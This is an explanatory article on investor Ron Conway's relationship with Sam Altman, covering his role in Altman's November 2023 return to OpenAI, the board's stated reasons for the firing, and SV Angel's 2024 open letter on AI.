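# Ron Conway's relationship with Sam Altman and OpenAI

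## Who Conway and Altman are, and their ties before 2023

Ron Conway is an American angel investor who puts his own money into very young companies. His early investments include Google, PayPal, Twitter and Airbnb, and his seed fund, SV Angel, makes small first investments in many startups. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Conway was among those who helped him get the job back within five days. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says Airbnb’s CEO and a ‘legendary’ VC saved OpenAI* that Altman credits Conway and Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, with saving the company.

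Conway may have acted out of a particular bond with Altman, or he may simply have done for him what he had been doing for founders since the 1990s, using contacts he already had. There is plenty of evidence from before 2023 that Conway routinely helped founders this way, but little that he had a particular bond with Altman.

### Small stakes and a long contact list

Conway studied political science at San Jose State University, worked at the chipmaker National Semiconductor, and in 1979 joined the founding team of Altos Computer Systems, an early maker of microcomputers, as vice president of sales. Altos went public in 1982, making him a multimillionaire. He left, returned as chief executive, and sold the company to Acer in 1990, according to the Fortune profile *Ron Conway is a Silicon Valley startup’s best friend* (Helft, 2012).

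Conway made his first angel investment in 1984, in Natural Language Incorporated, a Berkeley AI company that was trying to make computers understand ordinary language. It ran out of money long before the technology was ready to sell. Altos was a large customer of Microsoft, so Conway had access to Bill Gates, and he refused to leave Microsoft's offices until he had a signed one-page agreement for Microsoft to buy the company. Conway told this story on The Social Radars, a podcast that Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, hosts with her colleague Carolynn Levy.

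Conway became a full-time angel investor in 1994, when he teamed up with Ben Rosen, the chairman of Compaq, and the two decided to consider only internet software. A $30 million fund followed in 1998 and a $150 million fund in 1999. According to STVP's *Ron Conway*, a Stanford biography, he invested in more than 240 startups in the late 1990s. Many of them failed in the dot-com crash, but by Helft's account, gains from Ask Jeeves, PayPal and Google covered the funds' losses.

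That result also supports his method, which relies on one very large success to pay for many failures. In Y Combinator's *Ron Conway at Startup School SV 2014*, a recorded interview, he said he never expected to choose right every time. He preferred to pick a promising market, back the twenty best companies in it and hope that one of them won. By then he and his colleagues had backed more than 750 companies, about one in thirty of those they considered, and about 40% of the investments failed. Critics called the approach "spray and pray", and an anonymous venture capitalist told Helft that it amounted to an index fund, which tends to do worse than well-focused choices. Conway's team more or less accepted the comparison with an index fund but rejected the charge that they invested without doing research.

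Stakes of this kind give very little formal control. Conway's typical investment was $50,000 to $200,000, and SV Angel took no board seats. In 2012 he had no official operating role at the fund, which his partner David Lee managed. In the 2014 interview he said that he no longer vetted deals and only helped companies with "hard, unique problems".

Conway offered founders access to other people. Each startup he funded received the "partner list", an eighteen-page spreadsheet of more than 1,300 names from technology, banking, media and retail, and the promise of a few introductions to anyone on it. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz gave the best-known example in *Ron Conway Explained* (2010). Tellme, a telephone-software startup, was about to lose its most important potential customer. A Tellme executive who had never met Conway e-mailed him after eleven at night to ask for a meeting with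 the customer's chief executive that week. Conway replied within two minutes ("AM ON IT") and had arranged the meeting by morning, and Tellme won the contract.

Horowitz also set out the rules for using the network. Members needed a real relationship with Conway, had to respond when he called on them, and had to meet his standards of conduct or be shut out. Horowitz was friendly to Conway and admitted it, as each man had money in the other's fund. But Helft, writing as a reporter, described much the same thing, including investors' reluctance to criticise Conway by name when he might one day send them a deal.

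Conway also fought for founders, sometimes without their asking. After Mark Zuckerberg sweated through a difficult on-stage interview in 2010, Conway accused Walt Mossberg, one of the two interviewers, of bullying him and demanded a public apology. Zuckerberg had thanked Mossberg for a "good interview", according to e-mails Mossberg read to Helft. Conway gave a different account on The Social Radars, saying that he confronted the other interviewer, Kara Swisher, backstage and that Zuckerberg hugged him for it. In both accounts, Conway immediately and loudly took the founder's side against people with the power to embarrass him. Altman was not involved, which makes the episode a useful comparison with what Conway did in 2023.

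### Political friends

Conway had standing in San Francisco politics before OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015. In 2011 he became heavily involved in the mayoral campaign of Ed Lee, whom technology companies liked. At a party on his roof that October, he recruited guests, among them the Google executive Marissa Mayer and a pitcher for the San Francisco Giants, to lip-sync in a campaign video set to an MC Hammer song. The video spread quickly, and Lee won easily. Conway also raised $600,000 for Lee through independent expenditure committees, groups that spend on a candidate's behalf without giving to the campaign. That figure comes from a copy of Wikipedia's biography of Conway at Knowledge (XXG).

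According to the same biography, Conway spent more than $1 million, and raised millions more, to help Democrats win the House of Representatives in 2018. Nancy Pelosi led the House Democrats at the time, so the money served her cause, but it does not prove that she and Conway were friends.

The evidence that Conway had direct access to Pelosi comes from March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed while holding many startups' deposits. Conway worked around the clock to get the government to guarantee those deposits. In a 2026 interview, described in the episode list of The Social Radars, he recounts his conversations during the crisis with Pelosi, Barack Obama, Senator Sherrod Brown and Vice President Kamala Harris. This is his own account, given three years later, but it suggests he could reach Pelosi without Altman or OpenAI, since the crisis concerned a bank and came eight months before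 OpenAI's board fired Altman.

Gavin Newsom was mayor of San Francisco before Lee and has governed California since 2019. The sources consulted contain no dated evidence of a tie between him and Conway from before OpenAI existed. A long acquaintance is likely but unconfirmed, since Conway was a prominent donor in the city where Newsom was mayor.

### Altman and the Y Combinator years

In 2005, as a Stanford sophomore, Altman joined the first group of startups at Y Combinator, which gives new companies a little money and a few months of advice in exchange for a share of the business. His company, Loopt, let people see on their phones where their friends were. It struggled to find users, and another company bought it in 2012. Altman had become a part-time partner at Y Combinator in 2011, and in February 2014 its co-founder Paul Graham named him president. In *Sam Altman for President*, Graham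 (2014) wrote that Y Combinator needed to grow and that Altman was the best person for it. Altman held the post until 2019. While president, he founded OpenAI with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and at first he housed it in Y Combinator's nonprofit arm.

Conway's main business tie to Y Combinator predates Altman's presidency by three years. On 28 January 2011, SV Angel and the Russian investor Yuri Milner announced the Start Fund, which offered $150,000 to every startup in the programme, sight unseen. Yokum (2011) reports reactions ranging from "no big deal" to "you'd be crazy not to take this deal" in *What are the terms of Yuri Milner/SV Angel’s Start Fund $150K investment*.

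The money came as convertible debt, a loan that turns into shares when the startup next raises money, at a price based on what the new investors pay. Early lenders usually insist on a cap on that price, so that they still get a good number of shares if the company's value has risen sharply. The Start Fund asked for no cap, which was generous to founders. Each loan was also several times what Y Combinator itself put in, which averaged about $17,000. Andreessen Horowitz joined later and provided $50,000 of each $150,000 loan, according to SmartCompany.

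Fortune's *VC killer?* (2011) reported that other investors complained that SV Angel and Milner would get the first look at Y Combinator's companies, and that some saw "dumb money" and signs of a bubble. In its later history of the scheme, Y Combinator explained that it cut the extra $150,000 to $80,000 because the larger amount caused trouble when founders fell out with each other. The partners also changed, and SV Angel was no longer one of them by the last batch before Y Combinator ended the arrangement.

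For a time, Conway's firm had a financial interest in nearly every company that went through Y Combinator. It made that deal while Graham was in charge, and Altman inherited the relationship.

Conway was also a regular at Startup School, Y Combinator's event for would-be founders. Mattheij transcribed his October 2010 talk in *Ron Conway*. Conway returned for an interview in 2012, appeared again in 2013 (summarized at Summify) and came back in 2014, when his interviewer recalled giving Y Combinator's startups one piece of blanket advice about him, which was to take his money if he offered it. Explaining in that conversation why SV Angel hired people in their twenties, Conway said that in thirty years "I hope they're Ron Conway and they're being interviewed by Sam." Altman took over Y Combinator that year, so "Sam" is almost certainly Altman. The remark is a friendly joke made in passing,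 and it assumes the audience knows who Sam is.

The sources consulted contain no account of how the two men met, and no comment by Altman on Conway from before 2023. They had many opportunities to meet. Sequoia Capital, the venture firm Conway worked with most closely in his early years as an angel, also invested in Loopt, as Livingston noted while interviewing Altman on The Social Radars in 2025. By 2011 Altman was a part-time partner at an accelerator where every startup could get money from SV Angel. They very likely knew each other by then, but nothing from those years shows Conway treating Altman differently from the many other founders he helped.

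### SV Angel's stakes in OpenAI and its rivals

SV Angel has invested in OpenAI, according to two online investor directories, but neither gives a date or an amount. In November 2024, Seedtable's *SV Angel* listed OpenAI among the firm's recent investments and marked the funding round as unknown. F4 Fund lists OpenAI alongside two direct competitors, Anthropic and Mistral, as well as Character.AI, Hugging Face and the chipmaker Cerebras.

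Directories are weak evidence, and the missing date leaves open whether Conway's firm had already invested in OpenAI when the board fired Altman, and therefore whether he was protecting an investment. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 article in The New Yorker, the fullest account of those days, groups Conway with the "business partners" surprised by the news but does not mention a stake.

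The size of SV Angel's holding is just as uncertain. The firm's older habits would suggest a small one. By comparison, Vinod Khosla's venture firm paid $50 million for 5% of OpenAI, the largest first investment of his forty-year career (Fortune, 2026). But SV Angel had changed by the time AI companies were raising large sums. According to the Wikipedia article *SV Angel*, the firm stopped taking outside money in 2018, leaving Conway to invest his own, then started again in 2022 with a $269 million fund for more mature companies. A fund like that could make a much larger investment than Conway did in 2012.

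The holdings in Anthropic and Mistral matter because several prominent investors who had worked with Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he had a reputation for freezing out people who backed OpenAI's competitors. The article does not name these investors, one of whom said that those who put money into something Altman disliked "won't get access to other things". Altman denied a related charge that he had kept outside investors away from the best startups while at Y Combinator.

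If the directories are right, Conway doesn't fit this claim well, because his firm backed two of OpenAI's rivals and Altman was still thanking him in 2025. Perhaps SV Angel's stakes were too small to bother anyone, or Conway was too useful to lose. Altman's reputation may also be exaggerated. One exception can't settle the question, especially when nobody has published the dates of the investments. There is also no sign that fear of exclusion influenced Conway, who had spent decades running a network with its own rules about who was welcome.

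### Why investors had no vote on OpenAI's chief executive

In 2023, OpenAI's investors could not replace the directors who had the power to dismiss Altman. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive, so an investor with enough shares can replace the board. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit with a legally binding duty to benefit humanity. When it needed far more money than donors would give, it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns. Investors bought into that company, but the directors sat on the board of the nonprofit, which had no shareholders.

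Those directors had a duty to put the mission ahead of the company's success and even its survival. In November 2023 the six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, AI-policy expert Helen Toner, entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo. Four votes were enough to remove the chief executive. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the decision to remove Altman only moments before it took effect.

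Khosla later admitted that his firm had made a mistake by investing without considering that the nonprofit board was in charge, Fortune (2023) reported. Conway had no vote either, whatever stake SV Angel may have owned. OpenAI changed this arrangement in October 2025 by turning its business into a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, and the nonprofit kept 26%.

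## Conway's part in Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors told Altman on a video call that they had fired him. Altman phoned Conway, who was having lunch with Nancy Pelosi, and Conway held the phone up to her. "You better get out of here really quick," she told him. Farrow and Marantz report the lunch episode in The New Yorker. No second source confirms it, but the timing fits, since the board's call with Altman began at about noon.

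Over the next five days Conway advised Altman remotely and attacked the board in public, and on the night of 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back. Altman believes OpenAI would have fallen apart without Conway and Brian Chesky. But the directors gave in to pressure from OpenAI's staff, Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive, none of which Conway controlled. The best evidence that Conway made a difference is advice he gave on the first day.

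### The five days

The most detailed early account is *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a December 2023 New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. It draws on interviews with more than 25 people. Four of the six directors, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, voted to dismiss Altman in a fifteen-minute video call on 16 November. They acted quickly and in secret because they feared he would rally his network against them.

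When the directors told Altman the next day that he was fired, he at first asked how he could help. He promised to support the interim chief executive they had chosen, chief technology officer Mira Murati, but changed his mind within hours.

The directors told about fifteen OpenAI executives that Altman had lied to them, but said they could not elaborate for legal reasons. The executives said they would all leave unless the board resigned that night. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already quit. Altman considered founding a new company, and Chesky and Conway urged him to reconsider. The Times article quotes only Chesky's side of that conversation: "You should be willing to fight back at least a little more."

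Late that evening Conway posted on X that the firing was a "Board coup" unlike anything since Apple's directors pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985. "It is shocking; it is irresponsible," he wrote (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023, *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*). The board had said only that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications", so Conway could hardly have known the reasons for the decision he was condemning. He had defended Mark Zuckerberg just as quickly in 2010, after a rough onstage interview.

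By Saturday Altman was at home in San Francisco, where more than two dozen supporters had set up laptops in his kitchen and living room. Conway, Chesky and the crisis-communications specialist Chris Lehane joined by phone and video, sometimes for hours a day, according to Farrow and Marantz. Nobody has reported what Conway said on these calls. Lehane pushed for an aggressive social-media campaign, while Chesky passed criticism of the board to the journalist Kara Swisher.

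D'Angelo and McCauley had phoned Altman before eight that morning to ask him to help steady the company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested that Altman work for him instead. In its running coverage that day, Fortune (2023) relayed a Forbes report that a group of other investors planned to threaten lawsuits and, with Microsoft's help, to withhold computing power from OpenAI. None of the accounts places Conway in that group.

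The same coverage cited a report that Altman and Brockman were pitching a new AI startup to investors. Either Altman had not yet accepted the advice to stay and fight, or he was keeping the startup in reserve as a threat.

On Sunday Altman's side gave the directors until ten in the morning to resign. The directors were willing to have him back if both sides could agree on a new board, but the talks broke down over who would be on it, whether Altman should have a seat, and whether a law firm should review his conduct. That evening the directors chose Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati, who had sided with Altman. Altman told Chesky and others that he was going to Microsoft.

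Just before midnight, Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new lab and invited their colleagues to follow. By Monday morning, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might join them unless the board resigned. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman days earlier.

On Tuesday D'Angelo proposed Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, as a director. Altman liked the idea, gave up his demand for a board seat and accepted an investigation. Under the deal they reached that night, Summers and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, joined D'Angelo on the board, and the other three directors who had fired Altman left.

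### Altman's account in "Reflections"

Altman described Conway's help fourteen months later in a blog post, *Reflections* (Altman 2025). He thanked employees, friends, partners and customers in the main text, and singled out Conway and Chesky in a long footnote, writing that they "worked around the clock for days until things were done". He was "reasonably confident" that OpenAI would have fallen apart without them. He wrote that they used their networks "for everything needed" and that they "stopped me from making several mistakes and made none themselves".

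This is strong praise from the person best placed to give it, but it includes few details. The footnote doesn't list the mistakes or name anyone Conway called, and Altman writes that the two men surely did many things he doesn't know about. He also benefited most from their work, so he was likely to be generous with credit out of gratitude.

One of the mistakes was probably Altman's plan to start another AI company. He told Bloomberg Businessweek, in an interview published the same day as the blog post, that this had been his first reaction, and Rogelberg reports that Chesky and Conway both helped talk him out of it. Their advice could have mattered a great deal, because employees could hardly have demanded his return if he had publicly moved on, and the directors would have been freer to find a successor. Still, by Friday night Altman had several reasons to fight, including a revolt among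 his executives, and he might have reached the same decision without Conway.

In the footnote, Altman writes that he had "heard stories" about Conway's ability and tenacity for years, whereas he had spent a lot of time with Chesky and received a huge amount of help from him. The Times calls Conway a friend, and he got a call from Altman on the day Altman lost his job. But the footnote's wording suggests that Altman knew Conway partly by reputation, that Chesky was the regular adviser, and that Conway did for Altman in a crisis what he was already known for doing for other founders.

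Chesky was a friend of Shear's, and according to Rogelberg he helped broker the conversations between Shear, Altman and the company that led to Altman's return. Nobody has described a comparable negotiation by Conway.

### What made the directors give way

Both main reconstructions put the most weight on the threat of a mass departure. In the Times article, the directors had "little choice but to negotiate" once Nadella made his offer and the staff signed their letter. Farrow and Marantz describe the board as "backed into a corner" at the same point. They quote Toner, who said the options were to undo the firing or see the company fall apart.

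Sutskever gave the same reason under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes excerpts from his deposition, which became public in early 2026. When a lawyer asked why he had stopped supporting Altman's dismissal, Sutskever answered, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed."

The letter was powerful because Microsoft had offered jobs to the 700 people threatening to resign, which made their threat believable. Without that offer, resigning would have hurt mostly the employees themselves. Microsoft had the money and computing power to employ them all, and the board could not match either.

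Thrive, the firm Josh Kushner founded, gave employees a further reason to want Altman back. It had been about to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and many employees stood to make millions by selling. Farrow and Marantz report that Thrive suspended the purchase within hours of the firing and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Employees may have signed for other reasons. Some admired Altman, and some were furious that the board would not explain itself. Others hesitated and received imploring calls from colleagues. According to Quartz, Toner later said that people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Nobody has measured how common any of these motives was.

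Murati said at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report by 凤凰网科技. Toner said in her deposition that Murati had waited to see how things would turn out without realising that she was the one who decided it. Altman thinks the company would have collapsed without Conway and Chesky. He and Murati could both be right, but her part is much easier to check because she was the interim chief executive, told the board that she could not continue, and signed the letter.

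Trial exhibits are further evidence of Microsoft's influence. In a text thread from that November, Altman, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives discussed who should sit on OpenAI's new board. GeekWire reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud whom Altman's side had suggested to the directors. Conway is not in the thread, and the sources consulted quote no testimony that mentions him. This is weak evidence that he was uninvolved, because Musk's lawyers were trying to show that OpenAI had betrayed its mission and had no particular reason to ask who was advising Altman.

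Conway's part in Altman's return therefore seems real but secondary. He helped persuade Altman to fight for his job and then helped him do it, but staff, Microsoft and Thrive made the threats that gave Altman a chance of winning.

### Whether "coup" is the right word

Altman's dismissal was not a coup, because a coup is a seizure of power by people who have no right to it. OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss the chief executive, and they did not take power for themselves. They put Murati and then Shear in charge, and three of the four directors lost their seats when Altman returned.

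Conway's comparison to Steve Jobs's removal from Apple weakens his case for calling Altman's firing a coup. According to Lichtenberg and Ivanova, Jobs and Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, took their quarrel to the board in 1985, after disappointing sales of two computers, and the board sided with Sculley. That may have been a terrible decision, but it was an ordinary use of a board's authority. The business circumstances also differed, since Altman lost his job while ChatGPT was booming.

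The way the board removed Altman did resemble a coup. The directors met without him or Brockman, who was then the chairman, and gave Microsoft almost no warning. An employee shouted "This is a coup" at the directors that afternoon, hours before Conway's post called it one. Lehane went further than Conway and blamed rogue "effective altruists". Many people in that movement, which tries to do the most good it can, regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

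Conway told the Washington Post that "a rogue board of directors" had mistreated Altman. Farrow and Marantz quote the remark without a date, so he could have made it that week or much later. The word "rogue" was already in use by 18 November, when the Associated Press published *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023).

"Rogue" is a slightly better charge than "coup", because a board can hold legal power and still betray its duty. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made that argument to the directors on the first afternoon. "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die," he told them. Toner replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". Her answer horrified people and was a disastrous thing to say to anxious executives, but it correctly described the board's duty, which was to the mission.

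Altman later described the episode more mildly than Conway had. In *Reflections*, he called it "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He had won by then, which made it easier to be gracious, but his account still conflicts with Conway's picture of a rogue board.

### The board's reasons and the reply

The directors thought they could no longer believe what Altman told them. Sutskever had compiled some seventy pages of internal messages and personnel documents, with commentary, and sent them to the other three. Farrow and Marantz, who reviewed these memos, report that one begins with a list of patterns in Altman's behaviour, the first of which is "Lying".

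McCauley confirmed six specific reasons in her deposition, which Heath excerpts:

- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had said that a safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, when it had not approved them all.
- He had not disclosed a test release of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a safety review.
- He had not told the board about ChatGPT before its launch.
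- He had claimed, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.
- He had said that OpenAI's lawyers had excused a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety review.

Murati supported the last of these under oath, in testimony played at the trial in May 2026. She said that Altman had wrongly told her that the lawyers had cleared a model to skip the review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Her testimony is not wholly independent of the memos, because she had given Sutskever material for them. When Murati asked Kwon about the supposed exemption at the time, he replied in writing that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "not a big deal".

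Altman disputes other parts of this account. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the story about McCauley and Toner differed significantly from Altman's recollection. Altman has attributed much of the criticism to his tendency, especially early in his career, to avoid conflict. Farrow and Marantz found many smaller alleged deceptions in the memos, each of which a reader might dismiss on its own, but no single damning document.

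Altman's defenders pointed out that nobody had found a crime. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who sat on Microsoft's board, called around looking for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found neither. When Nadella asked D'Angelo whether Altman had done anything nefarious, D'Angelo said no. But the directors had accused Altman only of not being candid with them, and a board whose main task is oversight can reasonably dismiss a chief executive for that.

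The complaint about the board's silence is much stronger. Governance experts told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI's approach to governance was a mess, whether or not the decision to fire Altman was right. The directors had legal advice to say little. *OpenAI #12*, a post by the blogger thezvi that draws on Keach Hagey's reporting for the Wall Street Journal, explains that they also wanted to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. But they did not tell even Murati why they had fired Altman when they asked her to run the company. The post concludes that the dismissal was justified but badly carried out, and sworn testimony since then fits that verdict fairly well.

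The staff revolt showed that the board could not run OpenAI without Altman. But most of the people who signed the letter had never heard the accusations, so their signatures were not evidence that the accusations were false.

### The effort to clear Altman's name

Conway kept defending Altman after he got his job back. In December he texted Altman to ask whether there was a "plan B" to stop talk about the firing that Conway called unhealthy and untrue. Altman answered that he was working with the board, but that "they really want silence". Altman had helped to choose these new directors. In another message, which Farrow and Marantz date only to "after the firing", Conway demanded a public-relations offensive from Chesky and Lehane, writing, "This is REPUTATIONAL TO SAM."

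The departing directors had made an independent inquiry a condition of leaving. Summers and Taylor oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman would stay as chief executive and return to the board. It did not publish a report, only a statement of about eight hundred words that acknowledged a "breakdown in trust". People involved told Farrow and Marantz that no report existed, because the lawyers had briefed Summers and Taylor orally.

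That settled who would run OpenAI, but not whether Altman had misled the directors. According to one person close to the inquiry, it did not find Altman to be a model of integrity. Farrow and Marantz say it spent much of its effort looking for clear criminality. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency, while Taylor called it "thorough and independent" and some of the lawyers involved defended it. There is no written report, so outsiders can't check either view.

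Taylor did disclose one conclusion in May 2024, when Toner spoke publicly about the firing. In a statement quoted by Windows Central, he said the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. This seems to conflict with McCauley's deposition, in which three of the six reasons involve safety reviews. Both can be true if the directors objected to what Altman had told them about the reviews and were not claiming that the products were dangerous. But false assurances to a board about safety checks are still a safety problem of some kind, even if no product has yet done any harm.

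The federal court ruled against Musk, KQED reported. His case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a business, so the court did not have to decide whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

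## What Conway has said in public about Altman, OpenAI and AI safety

Conway has said little in public about AI safety. His firm published an open letter on AI in March 2024, and The New Yorker quoted a few of his remarks two years later. He has talked much more about loyalty to founders, which probably explains his view of Altman better than any opinion about AI.

### The SV Angel letter

On 4 March 2024, just over three months after Altman got his job back, Conway's firm, SV Angel, published *Build AI for a Better Future*, an open letter of fewer than 300 words. The signatories call on "everyone to build, broadly deploy, and use AI". They promise tutors for anyone who wants to learn, better translation, medical diagnosis, faster scientific research and assistants for everyday tasks. They expect AI to have an impact like that of the printing press, the combustion engine, electricity and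 the internet, but think it is unique in "directly augmenting human thought".

Only one sentence deals with what to do about risk, describing a "collective responsibility" to make choices that "maximize AI's benefits and mitigate the risks". The signatories do not name any of those risks or commit to testing a model, publishing a result or delaying a release.

The historical comparisons are less reassuring than they sound. If AI resembles the combustion engine, that is a reason to regulate it, because cars killed many people and governments responded with driving licences, crash tests and limits on exhaust fumes.

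Conway persuaded fierce competitors to sign, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the musician will.i.am and Y Combinator also signed, with Paul Graham and Jessica Livingston among the names Y Combinator listed. Four of the AI companies that signed, including OpenAI, also appear in F4 Fund's directory of SV Angel's investments.

More than 300 had signed within days, and 701 had signed by August 2026. The total isn't very meaningful, because anyone could sign through a form on the website, and the later names include founders of obscure startups.

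Altman posted on X that he was "excited for the spirit of this letter", as Davalos (2024) reported in *OpenAI signs open letter to build AI responsibly*. He added that AI would be one of the biggest factors in improving people's lives and that "we need to build it and make it widely available".

Elon Musk had sued OpenAI days earlier, accusing it of putting profit ahead of humanity, so some people suspected the open letter was a public-relations exercise. Michael Bennett, an AI policy adviser at Northeastern University, raised that possibility in TechTarget's *Open letter promising better AI for the future lacks action*, but he thought OpenAI had not started the letter. The suspicion is understandable because Conway had been pressing for a campaign to restore Altman's reputation. Still, getting Google, Meta and Microsoft to agree on a text in a few days would have been unusually fast, even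 for Conway, and the letter mentions neither Altman nor the lawsuit.

### "A nothing letter"

Critics mostly complained that the letter contained little. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told TechTarget that it made him furious "because it's a nothing letter". He compared it to announcing that we should all be good people. A VentureBeat columnist called it insulting to the public's intelligence because people were already asking about AI's effects on jobs, elections, war and the climate, and the letter addressed none of these.

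Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, criticized the letter more sharply in the same column, asking, "Who is this trying to convince, and frankly, of what?" Tech workers had used open letters to demand changes from their employers, for example over Google's work for the Pentagon, but in this letter the employers were addressing "everyone". Whittaker thought the companies were advertising good intentions while disowning their own power to make the changes.

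Whittaker's criticism is persuasive. Several of the signatories make decisions like when OpenAI releases a model, but the ordinary people they invite to help shape AI do not. The letter could also have been more specific. In the same week, another group published a letter asking AI companies to give basic protections to outside researchers who study the safety of their systems. A company can agree to that or refuse, and outsiders can check what it did.

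The sources consulted contain no reply from SV Angel to its critics. The closest to a defence are short statements that signatories added to the letter's website. Replit, a coding company, wrote that AI would make nearly everything better "despite the manageable challenges it represents". The software startup TigerEye called privacy and security "non-negotiable". Most of the other statements describe the signatory's business.

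Bennett was milder than the other critics and expected the letter to become more important over the following weeks, perhaps as part of a wider industry strategy. No later commitment resulting from it appears in the sources consulted.

### A different letter, nine months earlier

In May 2023 Altman had signed a much more alarming statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In a single sentence, the signatories urged the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), Altman's name came first. Microsoft's chief technology officer and the heads of Google DeepMind also signed, but nobody from Meta did.

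This statement was no more specific about remedies than SV Angel's. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail helped to attract people like Altman, because it left their companies free to do as they liked. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, responded to the complaint about brevity by saying that longer statements can bury the main message and that "people might object to small details". The same defence would work for Conway's letter, since hundreds of competing companies will rarely agree on anything precise.

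But the extinction statement puts AI in the same category as nuclear war, a claim many people reject, while the SV Angel letter puts it in the same category as electricity. One person can believe both if he thinks that AI will probably be a great benefit and that a small chance of catastrophe still deserves urgent attention. Altman may well have believed both. Anyone who read only the SV Angel letter would not learn that Altman, the head of its best-known signatory, had signed a warning about human extinction.

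The linguist Emily Bender, one of the best-known critics of Conway's letter, parodied it as a call for people to give up their data and accept less secure jobs. She had already dismissed the extinction statement because it drew attention to "Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and away from harms that companies were already causing.

### "Fatalistic extremists"

Two years later Conway gave Farrow and Marantz his view of people who worry about AI safety. He told them there was "a group of fatalistic extremists" who had taken "the safety pill almost to a science-fiction level". In internet slang, taking a pill means converting to a belief. The New Yorker is the only source for these remarks. It printed only a few sentences, and Conway may have said more.

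Conway does not name anyone in the article, so it is unclear how many people he meant. Some people think AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and they could arguably be called "extremist". "Fatalistic" is a strange word for people who campaign for safety laws, since a fatalist would see no point in campaigning.

If Conway meant everyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, he was including Altman, at least going by Altman's earlier statements. Altman signed the 2023 statement, and in 2015 he wrote on his blog that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity while pursuing some unrelated goal. Ilya Sutskever, who compiled the memos against Altman, was OpenAI's chief scientist. A former employee told Farrow and Marantz that Sutskever had become "super safety-pilled" as he came to think that human-level AI was close. Sutskever could have been wrong about that, but he had helped build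 the technology and wasn't getting his ideas from films.

The label also poorly describes the board's case against Altman, because someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy can still object to a chief executive who misleads the board.

### Judging Altman by the numbers

In his other remark, Conway defended Altman's record. He said Altman's "mission is measured by numbers" and that, given OpenAI's success, "it's hard to argue with the numbers."

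There is a good argument behind this. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. An AI model that stays in a laboratory benefits almost nobody. OpenAI said on the SV Angel letter's site that 100 million people were using its models every week and 2 million developers were building with them. These people could stop whenever they liked, and they know better than a director or a campaigner whether ChatGPT helps them with their work. Investors also saw value in OpenAI, putting more than $120 billion into it in a single funding round. Farrow and Marantz acknowledge that the lapses in safety review that had alarmed the old board caused no security crisis.

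This is a convincing argument that OpenAI makes useful products, but a much weaker answer to the people who fired Altman. Users can tell whether an answer was helpful, but they cannot see whether anyone checked the model before its release, so the number of weekly users is not evidence that anyone did. Even Helen Toner, a director, learned that a safety panel had not approved all of GPT-4's features only because she asked for the paperwork.

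Growth is an especially poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. A company that takes a small risk of catastrophe every year looks like a safe company until the catastrophe happens, and it may grow faster because it spends less time on precautions. Much of the harm could also fall on people who never chose to use the product.

Conway's measure is even odder in light of OpenAI's founding documents. In its charter, the company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Fulfilling its mission could therefore have required OpenAI to give up its customers. Most businesses would never promise this. People familiar with OpenAI's governing documents told Farrow and Marantz that the company has since diluted the charter until it means nothing, but the board's duty was still to the mission when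 it fired Altman in 2023.

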